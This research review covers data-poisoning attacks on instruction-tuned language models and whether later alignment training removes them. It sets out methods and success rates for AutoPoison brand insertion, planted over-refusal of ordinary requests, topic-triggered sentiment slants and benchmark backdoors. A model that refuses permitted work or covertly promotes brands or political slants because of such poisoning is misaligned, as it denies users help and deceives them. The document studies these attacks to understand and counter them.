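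Shu and colleagues also had language models grade answers that the oracle wrote with and without the added instruction. GPT-4 gave the ordinary answers an average of 8.07 out of 10 and the answers with the brand 7.95. GPT-3.5-turbo's averages were 8.93 and 8.29. Grades for individual answers varied by two or three points, so a developer who filtered training data by these grades would probably miss most of this poison.

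### How often the brand appeared

The main tests used OPT, a family of pretrained models from Meta, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The training set contained 52,000 requests with answers written by GPT-4. Shu and colleagues drew 5,200 of these at random and poisoned enough of them to make up 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training set. The rest kept their original answers. Each model went through the data three times.

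Each model then answered 15,011 requests from Dolly, a collection written by people. The score was the share of answers that named McDonald's at least once. Dolly contains a different mix of tasks from the training set, so this tested whether the behavior carried over to unfamiliar requests.

The share rose with the poisoning rate, and larger models picked up the habit more readily. It was never large, though. Even the most affected OPT model named McDonald's in fewer than 8% of its answers, and the model with 1.3 billion parameters reached only about 3%. (A 2026 rerun on newer small models, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found between 4% and 7.4% at the 10% rate.)

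*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* cites the AutoPoison experiments as evidence that models of different sizes can be equally susceptible to poisoning. The brand results are hard to reconcile with that claim. The over-refusal results fit it somewhat better, since the middle-sized model learned that behaviour fastest.

AutoPoison looks less efficient than virtual prompt injection, which slanted nearly half of the answers about Biden at a poisoning rate of 1%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two attacks distribute their poisoned examples. In virtual prompt injection, nearly all the training examples about Biden were planted. In AutoPoison, even at the 10% rate, clean answers outnumber poisoned ones by nine to one on every kind of request. A model that matched this data exactly would name McDonald's in about a tenth of its answers.

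Shu and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, which may have lowered the share further. A brand mention with a one-in-ten chance of appearing would then show up only when the request, such as a question about food or companies, already made the brand a likely continuation. Chatbots usually choose at random among likely tokens, which might produce more mentions, but Shu and colleagues did not test this.

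### What the answers looked like

Some of the insertions fit naturally into the answer. When asked which hot-spring villages in Japan suit foreign tourists, an OPT model trained on data that was 5% poisoned listed several and added that a visitor in a hurry could grab a bite at McDonald's. The same model explained what a REST API is (a common way for programs to exchange data) much as the clean model did, then named McDonald's as one of the companies that use REST APIs.

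Other answers are odd enough for a user to notice. The same model described a *Calvin and Hobbes* strip in which Calvin talks Hobbes into going to McDonald's. In another case, a poisoned model gave "McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain" as an example of an unpopular opinion. This counts as a success because tone doesn't affect the score, so a high score doesn't mean the brand is getting good publicity.

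Poisoning added the brand but had little effect on the quality of the answers. At the 10% rate, the perplexity of the largest OPT model's answers rose from 2.55 to 2.78, and coherence fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Shu and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks on the model with 1.3 billion parameters and found no significant loss. But those tests could hardly have revealed one, because even the clean model did little better than guessing. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, the clean model scored 25.39% and the poisoned one 25.36%.

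### Other models, oracles and brands

Shu and colleagues repeated the brand attack on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Llama 2. At poisoning rates up to 5%, Llama's answers mentioned McDonald's about as often as the largest OPT model's did. Answers from Llama 2, the newest of the three models, mentioned it less often.

Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, worked about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo as the oracle, so the attacker doesn't need a leading commercial model.

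The team also tried three other pieces of content: "Ristorante Pecorino", a rare name that clearly suggests a restaurant; "Snake Emporium", an invented, ambiguous name; and a link to a YouTube video. All three appeared in the poisoned models' answers. The models reproduced the link exactly and described it to suit the request, as a recipe in one answer and a guide to planning a first date in another.

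The invented brand appeared most often. This may be because the model had learned no other associations with the name in pretraining, but that is a guess, since only one invented name was tested. Mentions were again rare, with fewer than 300 in 15,011 answers for each of the four pieces of content.

### Over-refusal as a second goal

The same pipeline can make a model less helpful. The attacker instead adds the instruction "Tell me why you cannot answer the following question:" and uses the oracle's reasons for not answering as the training answers. When asked which US state is the largest, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to real-time information.

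Shu and colleagues counted only refusals that gave a reason, because a bare apology would look suspicious. They first kept only answers containing "as an AI", then used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whether each one was a refusal with a reason. Every OPT model produced fewer than 500 such refusals in the 15,011 tests. Telling the oracle to act as a cautious assistant made the attack stronger. But the more often a fixed, handwritten refusal appeared in the training data, the fewer refusals with reasons the model gave.

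A grader can catch over-refusal more easily than a brand name. GPT-4 gave the oracle's refusals an average score of 4.36 and its ordinary answers 8.07. Later training that rewards helpful answers should therefore discourage these refusals.

### What follows from having no trigger

AutoPoison's brand mentions don't depend on a trigger, so a tester can expose them with few ordinary requests. If a model names McDonald's in 6% of its answers, 50 requests have about a 95% chance of producing at least one mention. At 1%, the same chance requires about 300 requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* accordingly ranks AutoPoison as the least stealthy of the three instruction-tuning attacks it compares.

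Because AutoPoison has no trigger, far more of the later training data can also affect its habit of naming the brand. If that data mentions Biden as rarely as Alpaca's did, only about 27 of 200,000 new examples would mention him, while an AutoPoison model might name McDonald's in response to any of the 200,000. To remove the habit, though, the training has to favour answers without the brand, and GPT-4's nearly equal grades suggest that a general quality judge would show little preference for them.

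Shu and colleagues did not test whether the poisoning persists through later training. They mention RLHF as a further step after instruction tuning, but their experiments start from pretrained models, apply SFT once and measure the result. They list filtering poisoned data as future work and do not discuss what later training would do to the poisoning. Of the 65 papers on poisoning language models in the systematic review, 23 bear on whether a poison persists through further fine-tuning, but the review does not discuss AutoPoison under that heading. The 2026 rerun applied BEEAR, a method for removing backdoors, to models poisoned to over-refuse, and the results varied widely between models. It did not apply BEEAR to the models trained to name McDonald's.

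## Do these attacks still work on newer models?

The models in the 2023 experiments are now several generations old. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a May 2026 survey, provides the most direct rerun. Its team tested many of the published attacks under common conditions, poisoning the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 base models and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. AutoPoison had about the same modest effect as in 2023. Virtual prompt injection (VPI) still made the models behave differently on a chosen topic, but the slant against Joe Biden did not appear.

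### A rerun of both attacks

The survey team trained all the weights of each model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, poisoning 10% of them for AutoPoison and 1% for VPI. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the poisoned answers for VPI and judged the sentiment of the results. The table gives the percentage of test answers that showed each behaviour.

| Attack and behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
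|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPoison: names McDonald's | 4.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| AutoPoison: refuses an ordinary request | 27.0 | 26.6 | 24.4 |
| VPI against Biden: negative about Biden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VPI against Biden: positive about Biden | 69.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| VPI against Biden: positive on related topics | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VPI on Python: inserts the planted line | 69.0 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| VPI on Python: inserts it on related topics | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

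The brand results agree with the original ones, in which the most affected model named McDonald's in just under 8% of its answers. The new test was probably a little easier because its 500 requests came from Alpaca, which also supplied the training data, whereas the original test used a separate collection. The three models differ by at most 17 answers out of 500, which is weak evidence about which model is more vulnerable.

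Over-refusal looks far stronger than in the original experiments, which found fewer than 500 refusals in 15,011 answers, or about 3%. Those experiments counted only refusals that gave a reason, while the survey team counted any refusal of a normal request, so part of the increase may come from the looser definition. Even so, the models refused about a quarter of requests after training on data in which only a tenth of the answers were refusals. The brand appeared less often in the models' answers than in the training data.

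The Biden result is harder to interpret. The virtual prompt asked for a negative slant, and 44.5% of the answers Yan and colleagues collected were negative. The survey team got no negative answers, and about 70% were positive. They conclude that the attack did shift the sentiment, but in the wrong direction. This doesn't follow, because they give no figures for clean versions of the three models. For clean Alpaca, 82.5% of answers about Biden were positive, so 70% could be a rise, a fall or no change. The near-total absence of positive answers on related topics does suggest that something set Biden apart. But that absence is so odd for any chat model that the scoring or the choice of questions may explain it.

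*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* offers two possible reasons for the discrepancy. GPT-5.1 may have written poisoned answers with a different slant from those of text-davinci-003, the original teacher model, and it may judge sentiment by a different standard from the original judge. The second reason seems insufficient by itself, because a more lenient judge might call mild criticism neutral but probably wouldn't call most of it positive. The first is more plausible, since the original experiments suggested that a poisoned model picks up about as much slant as its teacher put into the examples. If GPT-5.1 responded to a request for subtle negativity with balanced or friendly answers, the models may simply have learned to give such answers. Rating the poisoned answers themselves would show whether this happened, but the survey does not report such ratings.

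The Python results support this reading. The virtual prompt asked for a harmless print statement, which a simple text search can find, so the results depend little on the judge or the teacher's attitude. The newer models inserted the line in 64.5% to 71.5% of their Python answers, compared with 39.6% for Alpaca, and almost never did so elsewhere, so they can evidently still learn a topic-specific habit from 1% of the data. The survey team's overall success rate for VPI, 64% to 72%, is less informative because it counts positive answers about Biden as successes, even though an attacker who wanted to damage Biden would have failed completely.

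The team also graded the VPI models' answers to general requests. Average grades ranged from 3.66 to 5.94 out of 10 and rose with model size. Without grades for clean models, we can't tell whether the poisoning made the answers worse.

Other recent work suggests that negative steering is still possible. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran over 1,000 evaluations of biased backdoors, including VPI. Topic triggers generally produced negative bias more effectively than triggers made of specific words, and both kinds were poor at producing positive bias. But the attacker in this study builds the model and can poison any amount of the data, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who can poison only 1% of it.

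Some results published under the name VPI are for a different attack. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a collection of backdoor tests on Llama 2 and Mistral models, uses the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each request as its VPI trigger. A model can learn to react to those two words without recognizing the topic, so this attack's success does not show that the original topic trigger works on those models.

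### Does it matter who writes the brand into the answer?

In 2023, poisoning worked much better with answers that a language model had rewritten to include McDonald's than with answers that had "at McDonald's" inserted by hand. A second experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* did not reproduce this. The team built a training set of 6,000 examples, split equally among English, Chinese and French, and poisoned 200 of either the English or the Chinese examples. They either inserted the phrase at a random position or had GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer around it.

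In most cases, inserting the brand by hand worked better than having a machine rewrite the text. The one exception was Llama-3.2-3B with English poison, where the brand appeared in 1.0% of answers after rewriting and 0.7% after insertion by hand, a difference of about one answer. The team suggests that a smoothly integrated name stands out less and so is harder to learn as a pattern, whereas the original explanation was that fluent text is easier for a model to absorb. The rerun produced too few English mentions under either method to show which explanation is right, but machine-written poison clearly doesn't always work better. The brand also never spread to a language that the team had not poisoned.

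### Larger models and the Gemma-2 exception

Yan and colleagues found that larger models in the first Llama family were somewhat easier to slant. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this more broadly, on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had already safety-tuned all of these models, but later fine-tuning still introduced a bias.

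The poisoned examples were less subtle than in VPI. Bowen and colleagues had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They kept 50 questions for testing and mixed between 25 and 100 of the others into training sets of 5,000 examples, for poisoning rates of 0.5% to 2%. The rest of each set was book passages for the model to continue. An automated grader scored the bias in each model's answers, and the researchers subtracted the model's score from before fine-tuning.

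To measure the effect of size, they fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{learned bias}=\alpha_{\text{series}}+\gamma_{\text{rate}}+\beta\log N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The terms $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ absorb differences between model series and between poisoning rates, so $\beta$ reflects size alone. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.040, with a p-value of 0.022. With natural logarithms, a model ten times larger would score about 0.09 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a real difference but a small one, given that the average bias learned by individual models varied widely. After the first pass, the estimate was only 0.021 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.40). Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster, but for political bias the evidence is stronger at the end of training than at the start.

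Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less bias. Bowen and colleagues analyzed it separately and corrected for having selected it because it looked unusual. They still estimated a $\beta$ of −0.141 and put the probability of a reverse trend above 99.9%. However, the eight series contain only three models each on average, so the slope for any one series depends on very few models. The smallest Gemma-2 was also more vulnerable than other models of its size. The trend may therefore come from an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually resistant larger ones, in which case Gemma-2 would not show how to make models resistant.

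This experiment cannot show whether the bias was limited to its target topic, because the clean data contained book passages instead of ordinary questions and answers, and the test covered only Biden. A model that had learned to answer every question like a television pundit could have received the same score.

The researchers also poisoned several OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum bias score, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also became substantially biased. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues later planted favourable sentiments in GPT-4.1 with data that filters failed to catch, though they did not test reinforcement learning.

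### Fixed words and general categories

AutoPoison inserts one name. An attacker could also teach a model to mention anything from a category, which would be harder to find by searching for a repeated word. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The training data combined 10 poisoned examples of one task, such as writing a poem from a title, with 1,000 clean examples of 20 other tasks. In the fixed version, every poisoned answer contained the same word, such as "Guatemala", while in the category version each could name any country in Central America.

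Injecting a fixed word worked better for some kinds of target, and injecting any word from a category worked better for others. When each poisoned answer mentioned its target five times, models reproduced a fixed year in 64.5% of their answers and some year from the chosen range in 77.9%. For people's names, the fixed version reached 50.4% and the category version only 12.7%. The category version did slightly better for places, while the fixed version did better for animals.

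The outputs show why. With years, the models learned a rule. The ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their answers had never appeared in the poison. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen, such as Bruno Mars. A model can infer the boundaries of a range of years from a few examples, but a list of celebrities has no such clear boundaries. Yan and colleagues had argued that a model can work out the limits of a topic from varied questions. These results show something similar for the content of the answers, but only when the category is coherent.

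Sun and colleagues identified several other influences on success:

- Five mentions in each poisoned answer roughly doubled the success rate compared with one. AutoPoison's instruction didn't specify how often to name the brand, so a more insistent version might have produced more mentions.
- Longer answers were harder to poison. With a single mention of a fixed word, success fell from 33.7% for answers of about 100 words to 11.4% for 1,000 words. Putting the word in the first fifth of the answer largely offset this, raising the rate for years in long answers from 13.2% to 45.6%.
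- LoRA gave a success rate of 43.1%, compared with 4.7% for training all the weights. Sun and colleagues think that full training dilutes the poison. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could account for much of the gap.

The third result doesn't mean that a developer who trains all the weights is safe from these attacks. The 2026 rerun also used full training, and the planted line of Python still appeared in about two thirds of the relevant answers. Yan and colleagues got a stronger slant against Biden from full training than from LoRA on a model of the same size.

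Model size had no significant effect across all of Sun and colleagues' experiments, which seems to contradict Bowen and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may arise because Sun and colleagues grouped models as small, medium or large, which mixes different families. Within families, their averages for the poem task mostly rise with size. The average rises from 33.7% to 46.5% between the two Qwen-3 models. For Qwen-2, it rises from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 52.2% at 14 billion, then dips to 47.6% at 32 billion. Gemma-2 is again the exception, falling from 38.4% to 35.8%. These are only a few comparisons on one task, but they look more like Bowen and colleagues' pattern than the overall result does.

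Most of these rates are well above AutoPoison's, even though the attacker planted only ten examples. The clean data contained no examples of the target task, so during fine-tuning the model learned the task only from the poisoned ones, much as Alpaca learned about Biden mostly from the planted questions. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, also found that poisoning works better when it targets one task. In one of their examples, a summary of a complaint about broken glass ends by recommending a fictitious shop called Gibble. With 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the training data, the model gave biased answers on the targeted task 69.4% of the time.

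Chaudhari and colleagues then used the poisoned model's answers to train a second, smaller model, a common practice called distillation. The second model gave biased answers 76.9% of the time. When they spread the poisoned examples over many kinds of request instead, the second model showed the bias about 6 to 29 times as often as the first on tasks that neither had trained on. Because other models generate much of today's instruction-tuning data, a developer's model could learn a planted advertisement even if the developer never used the original poisoned data.

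### A planted stance towards AI

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned data that also improves a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use it. In one test, inspired by VPI, they labelled training texts about AI as negative regardless of what the texts expressed. They then tested the models on new texts about AI, none of which were negative. With a tenth of the training data poisoned, Qwen2.5-3B labelled 99.67% of the new texts as negative, and Gemma 3 4B labelled all of them as negative. Qwen reached 99% with 100 poisoned examples in 10,000.

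This is a classification task, so it is closer to Wan and colleagues' test with James Bond than to steering an open-ended answer. A second test involved open-ended answers, but the planted behaviour was refusal. With 2% poisoned data, Qwen refused 91.67% and Gemma 99.67% of harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of an overdose. An attack that plants over-refusal can therefore be very effective when it is restricted to a topic.

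Topic triggers can also survive paraphrasing, which developers now sometimes use to produce synthetic training data. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned benchmark questions. The paraphrases always removed a trigger made of rare words, but they kept the topic of AI, used as a trigger, in at least 99.58% of cases, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the subject.

Poisoning the preference data was much less successful. Wu and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models with DPO. In a tenth of the pairs, the preferred answer criticized AI, while the rejected one gave similar information without the criticism. After DPO, the share of answers with a negative stance on new questions about AI rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B, an older model, but only from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

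The models had nevertheless learned the preference. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers in every poisoned pair. Before DPO, the critical answer was more likely in 6.5% of the pairs for Pythia and 1.3% for Qwen. After DPO, those figures rose to 98.7% and 99.6%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because DPO trains a model to rank two answers but does not directly make the preferred one likely. If the critical answer starts out a thousand times less probable than the neutral one, DPO can reverse their order by making the neutral answer extremely improbable while the critical one stays as rare as before. When the model writes freely, it may then produce a third answer that is also neutral.

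The result shows that a model can rank a slanted answer first almost every time and still seldom write one. The experiment doesn't measure how much less effective this poisoning is through DPO than through supervised fine-tuning, because Wu and colleagues did not plant the same open-ended stance with both methods. They also ran each configuration only once.

### Which findings of 2023 have held?

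The best-supported finding is that a small number of poisoned examples can teach a model a behavior confined to one topic or task. This holds for newer models, for code, refusals and inserted words, and for poisoning rates of 2% or less. Poisoning can still make a model insert a brand into answers on every subject, but the effect is weak. In both cases, the amount of clean training data for the same kind of request seems to matter most.

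The direction and strength of a political slant depend much more on the details. The attempt to turn models against Biden probably failed more because of the answers GPT-5.1 wrote than because newer models are more resistant, but nobody has rerun the attack on the new models with the old teacher's answers, or judged both sets of results by the same standard. The effect of model size varies between families, and the advantage of machine-written brand mentions may not generalize. None of these studies poisoned a leading model of 2026, and the direct rerun of VPI and AutoPoison only tested models of up to 4 billion parameters.

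## When should later alignment training weaken a planted bias?

The objectives of preference optimization and safety tuning allow some predictions about what happens to a planted bias after instruction tuning, but these rest on idealized assumptions and are not empirical findings. Preference training should weaken a bias if it compares biased answers with unbiased ones and the unbiased ones are usually preferred. It should strengthen the bias if the biased answers are usually preferred, and have little effect if the training data contains no such comparisons.

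### Which comparisons push against a bias?

In symbols, the gradient of the DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training on each pair pushes the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ up and that of the rejected answer $y_l$ down. The weight $w$ on this push is larger when the model has moved towards the rejected answer relative to the reference model.

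Now let $b$ record whether an answer shows the planted bias. The probability of an answer is the probability of getting that kind of answer at all, times the probability of those exact words given the kind:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\log\pi(b\mid x)+\log\pi(y\mid b,x).$$

A pair directly changes how often the bias appears only if one answer is biased and the other is not. Otherwise, the term $\log\pi(b\mid x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels in the difference between their log-probabilities, so the pair teaches the model only which wording is better.

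Training data can mention a topic without opposing a slant on it. Sanderson and colleagues reprint a pair from a public harmlessness dataset in which the user asks how to ambush Joe Biden. In the preferred answer, the assistant claims to have no idea, and in the rejected one it says this is a very serious question. Neither answer expresses a view of Biden, so the pair would not teach a model with a planted slant against him to drop it.

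The same condition applies to RLHF. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how preference training changes any measurable behaviour, using flattery of the user's beliefs as their main case. They point out that a reward model can learn to score answers with the behaviour differently from answers without it only from comparisons between the two.

The reference model makes a planted bias somewhat harder to remove. At the start of DPO, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so $w$ is exactly one half for every pair. Even if the poisoned model strongly favours the biased answer in a pair, that pair gets no extra weight, because DPO measures only how far the model has moved from where training began. In RLHF, the KL penalty likewise favours keeping the bias.

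### How far should the bias move?

The closed-form solution that RLHF and DPO share, with its factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ for each answer, turns this into numbers. Suppose that every biased answer to a request earns the same reward, that every unbiased answer earns another, and that $\Delta$ is the first reward minus the second. Adding up the probabilities of each kind and dividing one total by the other gives

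$$\text{new odds of bias}=\text{old odds of bias}\times\exp(\Delta/\beta).$$

A model that promotes a brand in 10% of its answers has odds of promotion of 1 to 9. With $\beta=0.1$, if raters are indifferent to the promotion, $\Delta$ is 0 and the rate stays at 10%. A $\Delta$ of −0.2 multiplies the odds by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, and the rate falls to 1.5%. A $\Delta$ of +0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the rate rises to 45%. The second row of the table starts from 44.5%, the share of answers about Biden that were negative after the original attack.

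| Rate before preference training | Gap −0.2 | Gap 0 | Gap +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 10% | 45% |
| 44.5% | 9.8% | 44.5% | 86% |

A gap of 0.2 is small. On the scale that reward models and DPO use, it means the preferred kind of answer wins 55% of comparisons. So a barely noticeable preference among raters could remove most of a bias or multiply it several times, provided training reaches the optimum.

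Even then, some of the bias remains. Cutting the brand from 10% to 1.5% of answers raises the average reward by 0.017 and the KL penalty by 0.006. Removing the last 1.5% would raise the reward by only 0.003 more and the penalty by another 0.004. A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the bias. At $\beta = 0.5$, with the gap of −0.2, the brand still appears in 6.9% of answers.

Some developers run several rounds of preference training, using the latest model as the new reference each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that $k$ such rounds have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Two rounds would take the brand from 10% to 0.2% if raters slightly disliked it, and to 86% if they slightly liked it. If they had no preference, it would stay at 10% after any number of rounds. The equivalence is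 only approximate in practice, since repeated rounds produced better answers than a single round with a lower $\beta$.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats each request separately and assumes that training covers requests of that type. It also assumes a perfectly trained reward model and an optimizer that finds the exact solution. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge both idealizations in their analysis.

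Another assumption is that all biased answers earn the same reward. In the general result of Shapira and colleagues, the odds of a biased answer are multiplied by the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over biased answers divided by its average over unbiased ones. Because the exponential magnifies high rewards, a few excellent biased answers can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose unbiased answers earn 0, nine tenths of the biased answers are clumsy and earn −0.2, and the remaining tenth are well written and earn +0.3. Although the biased answers are worse on average, at $\beta=0.1$ their share of all answers rises from 10% to 19%, and about 94% of them are now the well-written kind. Preference training might thus remove a brand's silliest appearances, such as the one in the *Calvin and Hobbes* answer, and leave a bias that is harder to notice.

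Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a description that needs neither an exact optimum nor a KL penalty. They show that a training step changes the average level of a trait by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

where $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step multiplied that answer's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. A bias falls if the step favours answers without it, for whatever reason. If the model never shows the bias, or always does, $s$ doesn't vary and the step can't change its frequency. The equation accounts for a change after the fact, though; to forecast one, you would need to know $\omega$ in advance.

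### Do the data contain the right comparisons?

Coverage depends on what the requests are about and who wrote the answers. In the standard form of DPO, the instruction-tuned model writes both answers in each pair. If it names a brand in 10% of its answers, 18% of pairs will have the brand in exactly one answer. A set of 200,000 pairs would then contain about 36,000 that could train the model against naming the brand. A model that is negative about Biden in 44.5% of relevant answers would produce one negative answer and one that isn't in about half of the relevant pairs, but if only 27 of the 200,000 requests mention Biden, there would be about 13 such pairs.

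Many developers now build preference pairs from other models' answers. Most of Olmo 3's pairs come from two Qwen models, which would be unlikely to share a bias planted in Olmo's own instruction-tuning data. Even a brand that the poisoned model inserts everywhere might then be absent from both answers in nearly every pair. RLHF with PPO avoids this problem because the reward model scores answers written by the model being trained.

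One variant of DPO might incidentally weaken a planted bias. When the instruction-tuned model that produced the preference pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a new reference model to imitate the preferred answers. If a developer started this step from a poisoned model, the extra supervised training on clean data could dilute the bias before DPO began.

### Do raters notice the bias, and do they mind?

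People often miss promotion in a chatbot's answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an ebook, most of them with help from a chatbot and the rest with a search engine. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to persuade people to pick sponsored books, 22.3% of its users reported noticing any bias. When they also told it to hide its intent, 14.6% did. Fewer people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot hid its intent, but 40.7% still did, compared with 22.4% of those using the search engine.

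Suppose that raters were equally observant, that those who noticed a promotion always chose the other answer, and that the rest chose at random. If 14.6% noticed, the clean answer would win 57% of comparisons, enough to cut a 10% promotion rate to 0.6% at $\beta=0.1$. So a minority of attentive raters could be sufficient. But if the others chose the promotional answer 60% of the time, that answer would win 51% of all comparisons and the promotion rate would rise from 10% to 15%.

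That second case is plausible. In an experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that chatbot answers containing undisclosed advertising seemed more credible and helpful than answers without it. Even when the chatbot disclosed its advertising, 49% of participants noticed no ads. But the participants in both studies were users, and a rater comparing two answers side by side may spot an odd brand name more easily.

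Raters can also change a bias without reacting to it. A preference label records which answer is better but not why, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) emphasize in *Alignment Tampering*. If biased answers are more useful, a rater who cares only about usefulness will favour them. The quality of the poisoned answers therefore matters. In virtual prompt injection, the same teacher model wrote the poisoned and clean answers, so neither had an obvious advantage. In the main AutoPoison experiments, GPT-4 wrote the clean answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the poisoned ones, so the answers that mentioned the brand may have been slightly worse written. An attacker who used a better model than the developer did could make the poisoned answers the better ones.

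Style may also matter. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits go with winning on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Winning answers tended to be longer, more structured, more factually accurate and more confident, and to include more examples. Losing answers were more often evasive, open about uncertainty, or refusals. These are correlations, and fairly weak ones, but voters could favor a confident, one-sided answer over a cautious, balanced one.

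### What this predicts for each planted behaviour

The table applies these conditions to safety pairs, which contrast answers to harmful requests, and to general pairs, which contrast answers to ordinary ones.

| Planted behaviour | Safety pairs | General helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger phrase | Weaker, if training carries over to requests with the phrase | Little change |
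| Slant on one topic | Little change | Little change if the topic is rare; otherwise it depends on the raters |
| Brand name in answers on any subject | Little change | Little change if other models wrote the answers; otherwise it depends on the raters |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | Little change, or stronger | Weaker |

Safety pairs often contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, which is the difference that a jailbreak backdoor exploits. They don't cover whether a fair question about Biden's health care plan should get a critical answer. A model could become much better at refusing to help with weapons and still keep its slant, so a good score on safety tests would be poor evidence that the slant is gone.

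Training on general helpfulness pairs should weaken over-refusal the most, because raters can easily see it and dislike it. It should weaken brand mentions only slightly, because GPT-4 graded answers with and without the brand nearly equally. A topic-triggered slant could survive even if raters strongly disliked it, because they would hardly ever see it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards should have little direct effect on planted brand mentions or planted sentiment. A program that checks a sum gives the same score whether or not the answer mentions McDonald's. Without a KL penalty, though, the bias could strengthen or weaken as training changes the weights for other reasons.

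### Should negative slants fade faster than positive ones?

When later training covers the topic, raters who judge overall quality should penalize crude negative steering more than mild positive steering. In the GPT-4 grades that Yan and colleagues collected, a negative slant on Biden lowered the grade by 2.0 points and a positive slant lowered it by 0.7. The gap was similar for OpenAI and smaller for abortion. If each lost point lowered the reward by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.1$ preference training would multiply the odds of a negative slant on Biden by 0.14 and the odds of a positive slant by 0.50.

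The conversion from points to reward is arbitrary, and the grades compare whole models rather than slanted and unslanted answers from the same model. Positive tone is probably not an advantage in itself, since *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.017 between an answer's sentiment and whether people preferred it. The prediction therefore depends on negative steering lowering answer quality more than positive steering does, and it should weaken if the attacker writes subtler criticism.

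A test would need two models poisoned with opposite slants and then given the same preference training. The experimenter should compare changes in log-odds instead of percentage points, because the two slants start from very different rates.

### Could training on other subjects remove the bias anyway?

The argument from coverage would be conclusive if a model stored its behaviour on each request separately. Soubki and colleagues simulated such a model, with 512 requests and 16 possible answers to each. Training on one request left the answer probabilities for all the others unchanged. A real language model uses the same weights for every request, so training on one subject can alter its answers on another.

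To a first approximation, how much later alignment training weakens a planted bias depends on how closely the gradients for the subject it covers align with those for the biased subject. For example, training a model to give balanced answers about tax policy should weaken a planted slant about Biden to the extent that it changes the same weights as training for balanced answers about Biden would.

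Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found evidence that good behaviour can spread widely. They added a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and fairness to otherwise standard reinforcement learning at OpenAI. On 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power but without those data. When they left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations. Training on beneficial behaviour in health alone also improved behaviour elsewhere.

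Later training also carries over somewhat to jailbreak backdoors. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean safety data reduced a backdoor's success to nearly zero, even though the data didn't contain the attacker's trigger phrase. Under a strict reading of the coverage condition, the backdoor should have been unaffected. But the harmful requests resembled those in the safety data, and only the trigger phrase was new. Ordinary preference data may contain nothing that close to a slant on Biden.

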